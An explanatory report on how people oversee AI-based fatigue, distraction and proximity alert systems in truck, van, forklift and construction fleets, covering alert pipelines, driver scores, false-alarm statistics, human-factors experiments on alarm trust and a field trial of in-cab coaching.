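# Human oversight of AI safety systems in vehicle fleets, warehouses and construction

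## How a sensor reading becomes a safety decision

AI safety systems for vehicles and mobile machines combine cameras and other sensors with software that detects signs of danger and warns people. Haulage and delivery companies use them in trucks and vans, warehouses use them on forklifts, and building contractors use them on excavators and loaders. One widespread kind, the driver monitoring system, uses a driver-facing camera and software to detect signs of fatigue or distraction. When the software detects such a sign, it alerts the driver, someone else in the company, or both. It usually also stores an event, which is a short video clip with the speed, time and place. Most of these products leave braking and steering to the driver, so any gain in safety depends on what people do after an alert. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, check, override and act on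 what an AI system reports.

Besides the driver or machine operator, three people may handle an alert. A reviewer on the vendor's staff watches the clip and judges whether it shows what the software flagged. A dispatcher runs the day's trips and can reach a driver on the road. A supervisor is responsible for the driver's conduct and training over the longer term. Companies use these titles interchangeably, and in a small firm one person is both dispatcher and supervisor.

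Cameras supply most of the readings. Some point at the driver's face, and others point at the road so that software can estimate the gap to the next vehicle or recognise a stop sign. Telematics equipment records a vehicle's position, speed and movements and sends them to the employer or vendor, so it can pick up hard braking and speeding without images. Around forklifts and construction machines, radar, ultrasonic sensors and radio tags on workers' clothing also feed proximity alarms, which warn when a person and a moving machine come too close. Vendors also offer wearables, such as caps that record brain activity, but these seem to be rare in trucking. The most useful account of company practice is NHVR's *Fatigue and Distraction Detection Technology (FDDT)* (2024), a guide that Australia's National Heavy Vehicle Regulator based on 28 interviews with transport companies, vendors, police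 and others. The overwhelming majority of systems its interviewers came across were cameras in the cab, and they found no wearables in use.

Figures on how many vehicles carry such systems come mainly from the companies that sell them. Seeing Machines' *2024-25 Guardian Insights Report* draws on nearly 60,000 vehicles fitted with the company's fatigue cameras, which covered more than 3.7 billion kilometres. That is an average of about 62,000 kilometres per vehicle, closer to the mileage of a long-haul truck than a parcel van. Motive, an American vendor, collects dashcam data from more than one million "vehicles and assets", according to Work Truck, a trade magazine. Neither figure is a share of all commercial vehicles, and dashcam customers may not have every detection feature switched on. The products are also still changing. Geotab, another large vendor, announced fatigue detection for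 two of its cameras only in November 2026, according to Automotive Fleet's *Geotab Adds AI-Powered Driver Coaching and Fatigue Detection Features* (2026).

### A drowsiness alert in a delivery van

Suppose a van driver's eyes close while she is doing 80 kilometres an hour. Seeing Machines' *Managers Guide* (2020) describes what happens next if the van has the company's Guardian system. A camera tracks her eyelids and head position, and software in the vehicle measures how long her eyes stay shut. If they are closed or nearly closed for 1.5 seconds while the van is moving at or above a set speed, the software raises a fatigue alert. By then the van has travelled 33 metres. The 1.5 seconds is a threshold, the setting for how strong a sign of danger must be before the system raises an alert.

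The system first alerts only the van's driver, by sounding an alarm and shaking the seat with a motor. It then sends a clip to the vendor's centre, which is staffed around the clock, where an analyst decides whether it shows fatigue or something else, such as a driver squinting into headlights. If the analyst confirms fatigue, the centre contacts a manager within minutes, whom the delivery company has named in advance. The manager can open the event on a web page, see the clip, speed and location, and phone the driver. Some days later a supervisor may coach the driver, which means reviewing recorded events with her to change her behaviour. The event may also enter her driver score, a number that sums up her recent record.

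Other vendors design almost every step differently. Welbourne (2024), a Samsara executive, argued in *The challenge of drowsiness detection* that long eye closure comes too late as a sign, because by then the driver is nearly asleep. Samsara's software instead combines more than 17 behaviours, among them yawning, slouching and face-rubbing, into a fatigue score and raises an alert only when the score passes a threshold. Motive's *AI-powered Safety- Fatigue Detection* ranks six behaviours by severity, including face-rubbing (low), yawning (medium), an unintended swerve (high) and a microsleep (critical). A microsleep creates an event at once, while the milder signs have to occur together within a short period. Motive also has an older drowsiness feature that counts yawns, but its help pages give different numbers, three in two minutes on one page and two in two minutes on another.

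The order of the steps also varies. In the sequence Lytx describes, the device in the vehicle detects possible fatigue and sends video to the company's reviewers. If they confirm it, an alert goes to the driver and the safety manager at the same time. This should spare drivers some false alarms. However, waking a sleeping driver then depends on a mobile connection and a reviewer's judgement, whereas Guardian's alarm needs neither.

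Companies differ in which clips a person reviews. Seeing Machines' analysts classify every clip. In April 2026, Motive introduced software that gives each event a confidence score, according to Transport Topics' *Fleets Deploy AI to Enable In-Cab Driver Coaching*. High-confidence events go straight to the customer's screen, and Motive's staff check the doubtful ones. At Samsara, human review is an optional extra with a 24-hour turnaround. That is fast enough for coaching but too slow to help a driver who is falling asleep, so Samsara sends a separate real-time drowsiness alert to the driver and supervisor.

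### A pedestrian behind a forklift

The same chain is shorter in a warehouse. A forklift might be backing out of an aisle at 8 kilometres an hour, with a rear camera whose software recognises human figures and raises an alert when one comes within four metres. If a worker picking orders steps out three metres behind it, the forklift would reach them in about 1.4 seconds. A buzzer sounds and a lamp flashes, but whether to brake is up to the operator, because a reviewer or dispatcher would not have time to intervene.

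The distance setting here has the same role as eye-closure time in the van. At four metres, the software will also flag a colleague behind a barrier, or one the operator has already seen and waved past. These detections are correct but of no use to the operator, and enough of these nuisance alerts can make the operator less responsive to the next one. People other than the operator have only the stored record to work from. If a shift supervisor finds that half the month's events happened at the end of the same aisle, the remedy may be a mirror, a gate or a new walking route, and the operator's behaviour may matter little.

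On construction sites, excavators and dump trucks work on ground that changes from week to week, among people from several subcontractors. A machine operator and the people on foot nearby often work for different firms. The software reflects these conditions. Users of Caterpillar's *Safety Dashboard* have to create a site before tracking any safety data, whereas road-fleet products group events by driver or vehicle. *REDECA* (Pishgar, Issa and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 260 papers on AI and occupational safety in five industries and found that transport research concentrated on sensors for hazardous situations, while construction research concentrated on sensors for incidents.

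Field-service fleets, such as those of heating engineers or telephone technicians, are more like the delivery company but have fewer people involved. The technician drives alone, makes short trips, reverses and parks many times a day, and may have an appointments desk instead of a dispatcher. Companies that do local work told NHVR that constant mirror checks complicate distraction monitoring, and some wondered how relevant fatigue detection is on short runs. For firms with nobody watching the alerts, the guide includes a procedure in which drivers assess their own fatigue, take the break specified for that level and record what happened.

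### Seconds, minutes and weeks

The driver has a few seconds to respond to a tone, a light or a shaking seat, and cannot see the clip or the measurement behind it. The driver can look up, brake, open a window or pull over, though pulling over takes time out of the delivery schedule. NHVR recommends that companies give drivers an "absolute authority to stop", meaning that a driver who feels unsafe may stop and rest without asking anyone first. The regulator's reason is that companies generally do not receive alerts in real time, so for a while only the driver can act.

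The vendor has already decided what counts as danger. Motive's *Safety Events* gives the default for phone use as at least five seconds at 25 miles an hour or more. A driver who texts in four-second bursts at 60 miles an hour travels over 100 metres each time without watching the road, and the system records nothing. Employers can adjust some thresholds, within limits. NHVR found it unusual for a system to wait more than 2.5 seconds when the driver's eyes are closed or four seconds when they are off the road, or to start working only above 25 kilometres an hour. Motive lets employers turn fatigue detection on or off but change little else about it. It has separate settings for sounding an alert in the cab and storing the event. If an employer turns off the alert but stores the event, the driver learns of the behaviour only when a supervisor brings it up.

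The dispatcher has minutes to decide and more information to work with. For a suspected microsleep, Motive's screen shows a red banner with the words "Driver appeared to briefly fall asleep while driving", along with the clips, a map, the previous 12 hours of driving and a button that starts a live video stream. Seeing Machines offers no live view, citing the driver's privacy. The dispatcher can phone the driver, ask questions, order a break or send another driver. Passing an alert to someone with that authority is called escalation, and vendors and employers decide beforehand which alerts qualify. Seeing Machines' centre contacts the manager about fatigue but leaves distraction events for the customer to find on the web page. At Dohrn Transfer, an American freight carrier that uses Samsara cameras, most alerts go only to the driver. "They get so many nudges before it lets the company know,"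 its president, Robert Howard, told Transport Topics. Samsara has also begun using an AI voice agent to make the phone call.

NHVR's sample procedure shows how a company might structure the call. After one fatigue alert, the supervisor on duty (the dispatcher in this account) phones the driver and rates the risk. If the risk is low, the driver continues under observation. A moderate risk requires a 15-minute break, a high risk requires 30 minutes with the chance of a nap, and an extreme risk requires an immediate stop of at least seven hours. After a second alert, the driver must take at least the 30-minute break. After a third, the driver must stop for at least seven hours, regardless of their answers on the call.

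The ratings depend heavily on what the driver reports. One of the guide's forms has four questions, each worth up to ten points: how alert the driver feels now, how alert they felt at the time of the alert, how many hours they slept before the shift, and how well they slept. A total of 40 to 50 means low risk, but four questions can total at most 40. As printed, then, the form allows a driver to continue without a break only with a perfect score, which requires ten hours' sleep. A company that copied it might be stricter than it intended. Another form has a better question, whether the driver heard or felt the alarm. If the answer is no, the caller tells the driver to pull up and rest.

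For distraction, by contrast, NHVR advises waiting until the next scheduled stop to contact the driver, because a phone call to a moving truck is another distraction. Most companies it interviewed had about four distraction alerts for every fatigue alert, so most camera alerts don't need an immediate response from the supervisor.

The supervisor has days or weeks and works from a list. In Samsara's version, each event has a status: it needs coaching, the driver has had the coaching, the driver deserves recognition for a good reaction, or the supervisor has dismissed it as invalid or not the driver's fault. Supervisors can also look for patterns across alerts. NHVR suggests that three fatigue alerts across two or more shifts in seven days should lead to a long recovery break with a night's sleep and an investigation of the causes. A worked example in its guide covers all the time scales. A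 driver receives a fatigue alert, tells the supervisor on the phone that he feels fine, and is advised to pull over. After a second alert, he stops for half an hour and mentions that a teething baby is keeping him awake. The next day he and the supervisor address the cause by changing his shifts, because the early starts clash with looking after the child.

Vendors remove some events before the supervisor sees the record. Samsara's reviewers dismiss events that fall short of the company's definition of coachable behaviour, but crashes, phone use and blocked cameras skip this check and go directly to the customer. Counting rules can also hide how often something happened. Motive, for instance, stores at most two seatbelt events per vehicle per day, so a driver who forgot the belt twice looks the same on the list as one who never wore it. Drivers have limited ways to correct the record. On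 Motive's system, only an administrator can dismiss an event for them, while Samsara lets them ask for a review if the employer has enabled that option.

### How a driver score works

A score turns the list of events into one number per driver. Samsara's published formula starts at 100 and subtracts points for each kind of unsafe behaviour. For most behaviours, the deduction is the number of events times a weight, divided by the distance driven in thousands of miles. The deduction for speeding depends on the share of driving time spent speeding, and a few other deductions depend on the number of events per unit of driving time.

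Dana and Luis are two invented drivers who each drive 2,000 miles in a month. Dana delivers in the city centre and has eight hard-braking events. Luis has two, and the camera also records him twice with a phone in his hand. Phone use has a weight of 10. The employer first gives hard braking a weight of 2 and later raises it to 5.

| Driver | Hard braking | Phone use | Score with braking at 2 | Score with braking at 5 |
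|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 8 | 0 | 92 | 80 |
| Luis | 2 | 2 | 88 | 85 |

Under the original weights, Dana loses 8 × 2 ÷ 2 = 8 points and Luis loses (2 × 2 + 2 × 10) ÷ 2 = 12. With the heavier braking weight, Dana loses 20 and Luis loses 15, so they swap places although neither has driven differently. A threshold can also change the ranking. Suppose the system keeps the original weights but ignores phone use shorter than eight seconds. If one of Luis's two phone events lasted six seconds, it no longer counts, and his score rises to 93, above Dana's.

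Actual weights reflect the vendor's view of what leads to crashes. Motive's *Safety Score* lists the defaults for a dual-facing camera: 10 for phone use, 9 for following too closely, 7 for stop-sign violations, 4 for hard braking and 1 for hard acceleration. Each weight is the most a driver can lose for that behaviour, and all nine add up to 50, so no score falls below 50. Samsara derives its default weights from data on its customers' fleets and lets an employer replace them or count an event more heavily in bad weather or dense traffic. Fatigue events do not affect Motive's score, so the drowsy van driver's score would not change. That gives her one less reason to resent the alarm, but it also means that a supervisor who looks only at scores would not see that she was drowsy.

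Samsara tells employers never to base pay, dismissal or routes on the score alone. Bonuses may still depend on it, and Motive tells drivers on its help page that each company decides what score earns the full bonus. Past scores can also change. Motive applies new weights to scores up to a year old, and Samsara recalculates old scores unless the employer chooses to preserve them. If a company raises its braking weight in June, the ranking it used to pay bonuses in March may change.

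## Why rare dangers produce many false alarms, and how people respond

A fatigue camera can make two kinds of mistake. It can fail to raise an alert when a van driver's eyes are closing (a miss), or raise one when she is only squinting into a low sun (a false alarm). Engineers and psychologists analyse such mistakes with signal detection theory, a framework for any detector that picks a signal out of noisy data. The theory also includes two correct outcomes, an alert when the danger is present (a hit) and no alert when it is absent (a correct rejection).

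Changing the threshold reduces either misses or false alarms but increases the other. If the vendor shortens the 1.5 seconds of eye closure in the van to one second, the software will catch more microsleeps but also flag more long blinks. If the vendor lengthens it to 2.5 seconds, most of the blinks and squints drop out, but a van doing 80 kilometres an hour covers 56 metres with the driver's eyes shut before the alarm sounds. Only a better detector, such as software that can tell a squint from sleep, reduces both mistakes at once. Collision warnings have the same problem. Jones (2007), in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, explained that an earlier warning gives the driver more time to avoid a crash but is more likely to be unnecessary, because the sensor was wrong or the hazard has since gone away.

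Drivers can also disagree with an alert when the sensor was right. The driving-simulator study *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) separated false alarms from unnecessary alarms. False alarms go off at random and make no sense to the driver, while unnecessary alarms go off in situations that the algorithm classes as hazardous and the driver does not. Unnecessary alarms are nuisance alerts, like the forklift buzzer that sounds for a colleague behind a barrier. A vendor that counts only false alarms will report fewer bad alerts than its customers' drivers would.

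### What share of alerts is real

Drivers and dispatchers have no way of observing a detector's miss rate. What they learn from experience is how often an alert turns out to be real, which is its predictive value:

predictive value = sR / (sR + F)

R is the number of dangerous episodes per 1,000 hours of driving, s is the share the system detects, and F is the number of false alarms per 1,000 hours. The numerator is the number of alerts to real danger, and the denominator is the number of all alerts.

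In this example, two fleets use the same camera, which detects 90% of real episodes and raises 50 false alarms per 1,000 hours. Those figures are invented for illustration, but the fleets' episode rates, 56 and 1.3, come from an Australian study of fatigue alarms in trucks.

| Per 1,000 hours of driving | Fleet with 56 episodes | Fleet with 1.3 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Real episodes detected | 50.4 | 1.17 |
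| Real episodes missed | 5.6 | 0.13 |
| False alarms | 50 | 50 |
| All alerts | 100.4 | 51.17 |
| Predictive value | 50% | 2% |

Both fleets use the same camera, but about half of its alerts are real in the first fleet and about one in 44 in the second. Someone who drives 2,000 hours a year in the second fleet would get about 102 alerts, two of them real. For half of the alerts in the second fleet to be real, the vendor would have to cut false alarms from 50 per 1,000 hours to about 1.2.

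A system that makes danger rarer therefore also makes its own alerts less believable. Suppose the two columns show the same fleet before and after a successful safety programme. The alarms, phone calls and changed shifts have removed nearly all the fatigue and halved the number of alerts, but almost every remaining alert is false. The false alarms continue because they come from ordinary driving, where glare, sunglasses and glances at the mirror are as common as before. A dispatcher who judged the camera by last month's alerts might wrongly conclude that it had stopped working.

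Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate will mostly warn of collisions that were not going to happen, because collisions are so rare. They were writing when cheap, reliable radar was making collision warnings practical, and they based their argument on analysis rather than an experiment. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) had made the same point about detectors in general, including very sensitive ones with very strict thresholds.

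A stricter threshold helps only a little. If it lowered detection to 60% and false alarms to 10 per 1,000 hours, the predictive value in the safer fleet would rise from 2% to 7%. The system would also miss about 0.4 more episodes per 1,000 hours in that fleet, compared with 17 more in the more dangerous fleet. A strict setting is therefore easier to justify in a fleet that has become safer, although each missed microsleep is as dangerous as ever.

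Human review improves the predictive value more. An analyst who passes on 95% of the real clips and 5% of the false ones would raise it in the safer fleet from 2% to 31%. That figure applies only to the calls the dispatcher receives. With a system like Guardian, the alarm in the cab sounds before the review, so only 2% of the alarms the driver hears would be real. In the sequence Lytx describes, reviewers look first, so the 31% would apply to the driver's alerts too, but they would arrive later.

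### The cry-wolf effect

People who have had many false alarms respond to the next alarm slowly or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. It is narrower than alert fatigue, which can also come from alerts that are true but useless. It also differs from habituation, in which a repeated sound loses its effect whether or not the alarm is true. Researchers have studied habituation on building sites.

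*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports the most informative experiments on the effect. It also summarises earlier work that found a fairly sharp change in behaviour, with Getty's participants answering quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true and slowly when 25% were. In another early experiment, by Bliss and colleagues, most people responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, a habit known as probability matching, while about one in ten answered all of the alarms or none.

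Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. In the first, 56 students did arithmetic to order chemicals while an alarm system checked the quality of passing containers, about six a minute. When a red light signalled a fault, the student had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it through. The detector always caught 80% of the faulty containers and flagged 40% of the good ones. The experimenters varied only how common faults were, much like putting the same camera in two fleets with different rates of danger. As faults rose from roughly 5% of containers to 82%, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 10% to 90%.

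By the second half of the session, students responded to about 16% of the alarms when 10% were true, and to almost all of them when 70% or 90% were true. In the three groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored at least nine in ten alarms. Another 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all.

The students who ignored the alarms were acting reasonably. They earned two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, whether they missed a true alarm or answered a false one, and they could not tell true alarms from false ones. If fewer than half the alarms were true, they would score best by ignoring them all, which also left more time for the arithmetic. Students who answered some of the alarms did worse than they would have by answering none.

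The consequences of ignoring a real alert and responding to a false one are more unequal for a tired driver. Responding is worthwhile if the loss it prevents when the alert is real is more than F / (sR) times the burden of responding when it is false. That ratio is about 1 in the fleet with 56 episodes and about 43 in the fleet with 1.3. Looking up at the road takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing in either fleet. But in the second fleet, a driver who took a 15-minute break after every alert would stop needlessly for almost 11 hours in total for each real episode. A driver with deliveries to make is unlikely to do that, so an employer that wants the break taken has to make the alert more believable or the break less of a burden.

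The other three experiments let people check the alarms. In the second, 80 students could open a display that showed for certain whether the container was faulty, which took them away from the arithmetic for about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, students checked most of them and got 98% of their decisions on alarms right. But in the three groups with the least believable alarms, students completed about a fifth fewer orders in the arithmetic task than those in the first experiment. Raising the checking time to about 14 seconds in the third experiment made little difference. When the fourth experiment added a third task, the students whose alarms were 90% false again ignored most of them.

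This suggests that the van driver and her dispatcher will treat the same camera differently. The driver cannot check an alert, so she is in the position of the first group. The dispatcher can check, like the second group. On a busy night with several late trucks, the dispatcher is more like the fourth group. The comparison is limited because the participants were students in sessions of under an hour, they knew how accurate their detector was, and nobody could get hurt. Their least believable alarms were also true 10% of the time, compared with 2% in the worked example.

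Manzey and colleagues recommend binding orders when people cannot check an alarm and a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Airline pilots already have to obey the system that warns of a collision with another aircraft. NHVR's rule that a driver must stop for at least seven hours after a third fatigue alert, whatever they say on the phone, is also a binding order. The rule's first step, a phone call, is closer to a check.

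Another remedy is to grade the alerts. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, studied likelihood alarms, which distinguish a probable danger from a possible one. They reasoned that a plain on-off alarm leads people either to ignore alarms, which is unsafe, or to check every one, which is slow. Motive's severity ranking for signs of fatigue is a similar commercial feature. The evidence for graded alerts is uneven. Schuler (2024), in the University of Michigan dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, reviews an early experiment with six participants in which graded alarms helped only when the other task was hard.

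Trust also seems to fall faster than it recovers. Schuler describes a maritime simulation by Hutchinson and colleagues in which the accuracy of an aid for classifying vessels changed between 55% and 95%. Use of the aid fell more among people whose aid got worse than it rose among people whose aid improved. If drivers respond similarly, a software update that removes half the false alarms will not immediately win back those who have stopped trusting the alarm.

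Reassurance may not speed this up. In another experiment in Schuler's review, by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, people dispatched trucks in a simulated warehouse with an aid that was right 75% of the time. Some were told the aid was more reliable than it was, and others that it was less reliable, but neither changed how often people followed it over two or four days. By contrast, participants in a military simulation who learned the actual predictive value of a target-identification aid used it more appropriately. An employer could try the same with drivers by telling them how many of last month's alerts were real.

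### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

A warning system influences people even when it raises no alert. In papers from 2001 and 2004, the researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting when there is an alert, from reliance, which means relaxing when there is none. A forklift operator complies by braking when the buzzer sounds, and relies on the system by reversing without looking back because the buzzer is quiet.

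Meyer's account implies that false alarms should weaken compliance and misses should weaken reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this in a US Army-funded experiment with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. One group had no aid, and another had an aid that was always right. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of the 80 trials. One aid's 32 errors were all false alarms, and the other's were all misses.

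As Meyer's account predicts, misses did not slow students' responses to alarms. Students with the miss-prone aid responded in 0.37 seconds, as fast as those with the perfect aid, while those with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds. But false alarms also damaged reliance. Even before any alarm had sounded, students with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked the target worse than those with the perfect aid, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. They also detected failures less accurately than students with no aid at all.

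Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover, though they had not designed their experiments to detect one. Their participants saw a green light for every container that passed, whereas Dixon and colleagues used silence, as most vehicle systems do. But the aid in the Dixon study raised a false alarm in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure, and each group had only about eight students. Weaker reliance hurt those students because it took their eyes off the target, but it is not always harmful. A forklift operator who has stopped trusting the buzzer may look behind more often.

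Rare danger makes alerts less believable and silence more believable. In the fleet with 1.3 episodes per 1,000 hours, the camera misses 0.13 per 1,000 hours, or about one in nearly four years of full-time driving. Drivers therefore have good reason to treat silence as safe. They are also unlikely to discover a miss, because a missed microsleep leaves no alarm and no clip. People react to misses when they find out about them. In the second chemical-plant experiment, when the share of green lights that were correct fell from 98% to 93%, the share that students checked rose from zero to about 40%. With the extra task in the fourth experiment, students checked about 9%.

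*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automation. The review focused on software that advises doctors. Most studies found that such software improved performance overall, but it also introduced errors of omission and commission. A dispatcher makes an error of omission by not phoning a driver in the twelfth hour of a shift because there has been no alert. A dispatcher makes an error of commission by ordering a seven-hour stop after seeing a "microsleep" banner, without opening the clip, when the driver was looking down at a mirror.

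Automation bias and the cry-wolf effect can occur in the same company on the same night. The driver has stopped believing the alarm, while the dispatcher may have stopped looking at the clip. With the analyst from the earlier example, 95% of the alerts that reach the dispatcher in the more dangerous fleet are real, and few people would keep checking alerts that reliable. Schuler combined 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once with an imperfect aid. For every ten-point rise in predictive value, the share of alarms people followed without checking rose by about seven percentage points, and the share they checked fell by about five.

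### The search for a reliability cut-off

According to the best-known estimate, a system has to be 70% reliable before it helps. The estimate comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, who gathered 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid made performance significantly better or worse, then fitted a line of those scores against the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. Below that point, people tended to do better alone.

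The US Federal Aviation Administration repeated Wickens and Dixon's analysis to find out whether software that predicts conflicts between aircraft was good enough to put on controllers' radar screens. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, kept nine of the original studies, added three, and measured the size of each effect where Wickens and Dixon had recorded only its significance. Their line crossed zero at 65%, but this is weak confirmation of the earlier result because the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72% and all the harmful effects came from two studies by one research group. When those two studies were excluded, the line did not cross zero.

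A bigger difficulty for vehicle fleets is that these reviews measure reliability as the share of all judgements that are correct, including correct rejections. If 1,000 hours of driving are divided into 60,000 minutes, the camera in the fleet with 1.3 episodes is wrong in about 50 of them. It is therefore more than 99.9% reliable, even though 98% of its alerts are false. A camera with its alarm disconnected would score even higher. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the aircraft software, which passed or failed their cut-off depending on how many uneventful encounters they counted. They also looked for a cut-off in predictive value, but found no reliable relationship between predictive value and performance. A buyer therefore learns little from a vendor's claim of 95% accuracy without knowing what the vendor counted.

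Schuler also reported a figure near 70%, but it applies to predictive value and has a different meaning. When predictive value was above this figure, people more often followed alarms without checking, and when it was below, they more often checked first. The data on checking came from only three articles. The figure describes how people behave in laboratories, not the accuracy a fatigue camera needs.

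Some evidence favours a detector that errs towards false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots watch for conflicts with other aircraft while doing a tracking task. As Schuler reports it, they did better with an aid that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that gave equal numbers of each. This seems to conflict with the gauge experiment, where false alarms did more harm than misses. But the tasks differed, and each gauge aid made only one kind of mistake. A single ratio of false alarms to misses is unlikely to suit both tasks, and even less likely to suit both a forklift and a long-haul truck. How disruptive the response is, whether the person can check the alarm, and what else they have to do all seem to matter as much as accuracy.

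### What a person needs in order to oversee the system

These experiments concern how people respond to alerts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theoretical framework for when human oversight reduces harm. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which assigned people monitor a system and intervene when necessary. Oversight is effective, in this framework, if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The framework implies that overseers need enough information to recognise when to act, the power to change the outcome, time to use that power, and a motive to do so. The proposal is not based on an experiment, and its main worked example is hospital radiology, but these conditions apply easily to vehicle fleets, warehouses and construction.

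The driver has the most power, because nobody else can act in the first seconds. Her information is poor, and if the alarm is right, she is half asleep when she has to judge it. Her motives also conflict, because she wants to get home alive but also to finish the round. NHVR's "absolute authority to stop" addresses her formal power, but whether she uses it depends on how the last driver who came in late was treated.

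The dispatcher has better information and, after review, more believable alerts. He can order a stop, but the driver has to answer the phone and obey. Watching a clip takes less than a minute, but the chemical-plant results suggest that people skip checks when other work piles up. He may also have to explain a late delivery to the customer, which gives him a reason to accept "I'm fine" from the driver. A company could improve oversight considerably by assigning fatigue calls to someone who does not also manage the schedule.

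The supervisor can do nothing about the episode that produced the alert. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks at many cases and changes the system, the task or the organisation. The supervisor mostly does systemic oversight. With a month of reviewed clips, she can work out the predictive value of each type of alert. She might also notice, for example, that half the false alarms come from one camera's angle, and have that camera moved. She cannot work out how many episodes the camera missed, because her list includes only those that triggered an alert. She often cannot change the alert threshold, the most important setting, because the vendor controls it.

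People who enforce regulations and contracts handle the framework's third layer, compliance oversight. A small delivery firm may have nobody in that role. In that case, the person best able to change the threshold works for the vendor and is not responsible for the firm's drivers, and those who are responsible for the drivers cannot change it.

### The moral crumple zone

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already called this problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

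A driver in the safer fleet might get about 102 alerts in a year and learn, correctly, that nearly all are false. If she does not respond to one of the two real ones and crashes, the stored event would contain a clip of her closed eyes, the time of the alarm and no sign of a response, so the crash would look like her fault. The clip would not show the hundred false alarms, the threshold an engineer chose or the delivery times a manager set. A dispatcher who did not phone at three in the morning could look similarly at fault if the log showed the unanswered alert but not the other trucks he was dealing with.

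The best reply is that drivers have more control than this account suggests. A driver usually knows how little she slept, and she can stop. If the law or the employer excused everyone who ignored an unreliable alarm, the person best placed to prevent the crash would have one less reason to do so. Effective oversight depends partly on that motive. Holding a driver responsible for carrying on while drowsy also does not excuse the vendor for a bad threshold or the employer for an impossible schedule.

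This reply is persuasive for a driver who had two fatigue alerts and a phone call, could have stopped without losing pay, and kept going. It is much less persuasive if every stop costs her money or if the alarm had been wrong fifty times since it was last right. It is barely persuasive for a forklift operator who has 1.4 seconds to react to a buzzer that also sounds for people behind barriers. An investigator needs more than the final clip to tell these cases apart. The full list of alerts from the preceding months would show how believable the alarm had become, and the firm's treatment of other drivers who stopped would show whether stopping was a real option.

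## Field trials of in-cab warnings and supervisor coaching

Several research teams have used working fleets to test whether a warning in the cab changes driving by itself or whether a supervisor has to follow it up. Unlike the students in the alarm experiments, van drivers often have a supervisor who watches the recordings.

### Lights and coaching in two companies

*Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) describes the most thorough of these trials, which compared warning lights alone with lights plus coaching in 315 vehicles. Most of the team worked for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a government research agency. Two companies took part. One sent technicians to oil and gas sites in 163 pickups, and the other delivered to convenience stores in 152 refrigerated trucks.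 The trial ran from April 2012 to July 2014 at 20 sites in 12 states.

Each vehicle had a recorder with one camera facing the road and another facing the driver. An accelerometer triggered a 30-second clip when the vehicle braked, swerved or cornered hard. A small light near the mirror stayed green during smooth driving and flashed yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre. The light made no sound, and supervisors received no summary of the flashes.

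The vendor's staff checked the clips for about 60 kinds of risky behaviour and scored each clip's severity from 0 to 4. A clip could score 3 or 4 for one serious act, such as texting, or for several lesser ones together. During the coaching periods, supervisors aimed to meet every driver who had a clip that scored 3 or 4 that week and watch it with the driver in private.

The researchers assigned whole sites to groups, so everyone at a site had the same treatment. They randomised the 13 oil and gas sites but not the seven trucking sites. All sites began with a baseline period without lights or coaching. Some then had lights alone, followed by lights plus coaching, while others had the same stages in reverse. The control sites had neither lights nor coaching. At the end, every site returned to baseline conditions.

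The control sites also had cameras throughout, and a weekly poster showing how many miles the site's drivers had covered without a serious clip. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding lights and coaching to cameras and a poster, not the effect of installing cameras for the first time.

| Share of clips with a score of 3 or 4 | Sites with lights and coaching | Control sites |
|---|---|---|
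| Baseline | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Lights alone, before any coaching | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| Lights plus coaching | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| Lights alone, after coaching | 6.7% | 9.8% |
| After all feedback ended | 4.8% | 10.6% |

The control figure of 9.8% is for both middle periods combined. Driving also improved at the control sites, so a study without a control group would have overstated the effects of the lights and the coaching.

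Bell and colleagues reported the differences as odds ratios. The odds are the number of clips with serious risk divided by the number without it, and a ratio below 1 here means the odds fell further from baseline in the first group named than in the second. The ratio was 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.82) for lights plus coaching compared with control, and 0.61 (0.43 to 0.86) for lights plus coaching compared with lights alone. Lights alone did not differ significantly from control (0.86, 0.51 to 1.43).

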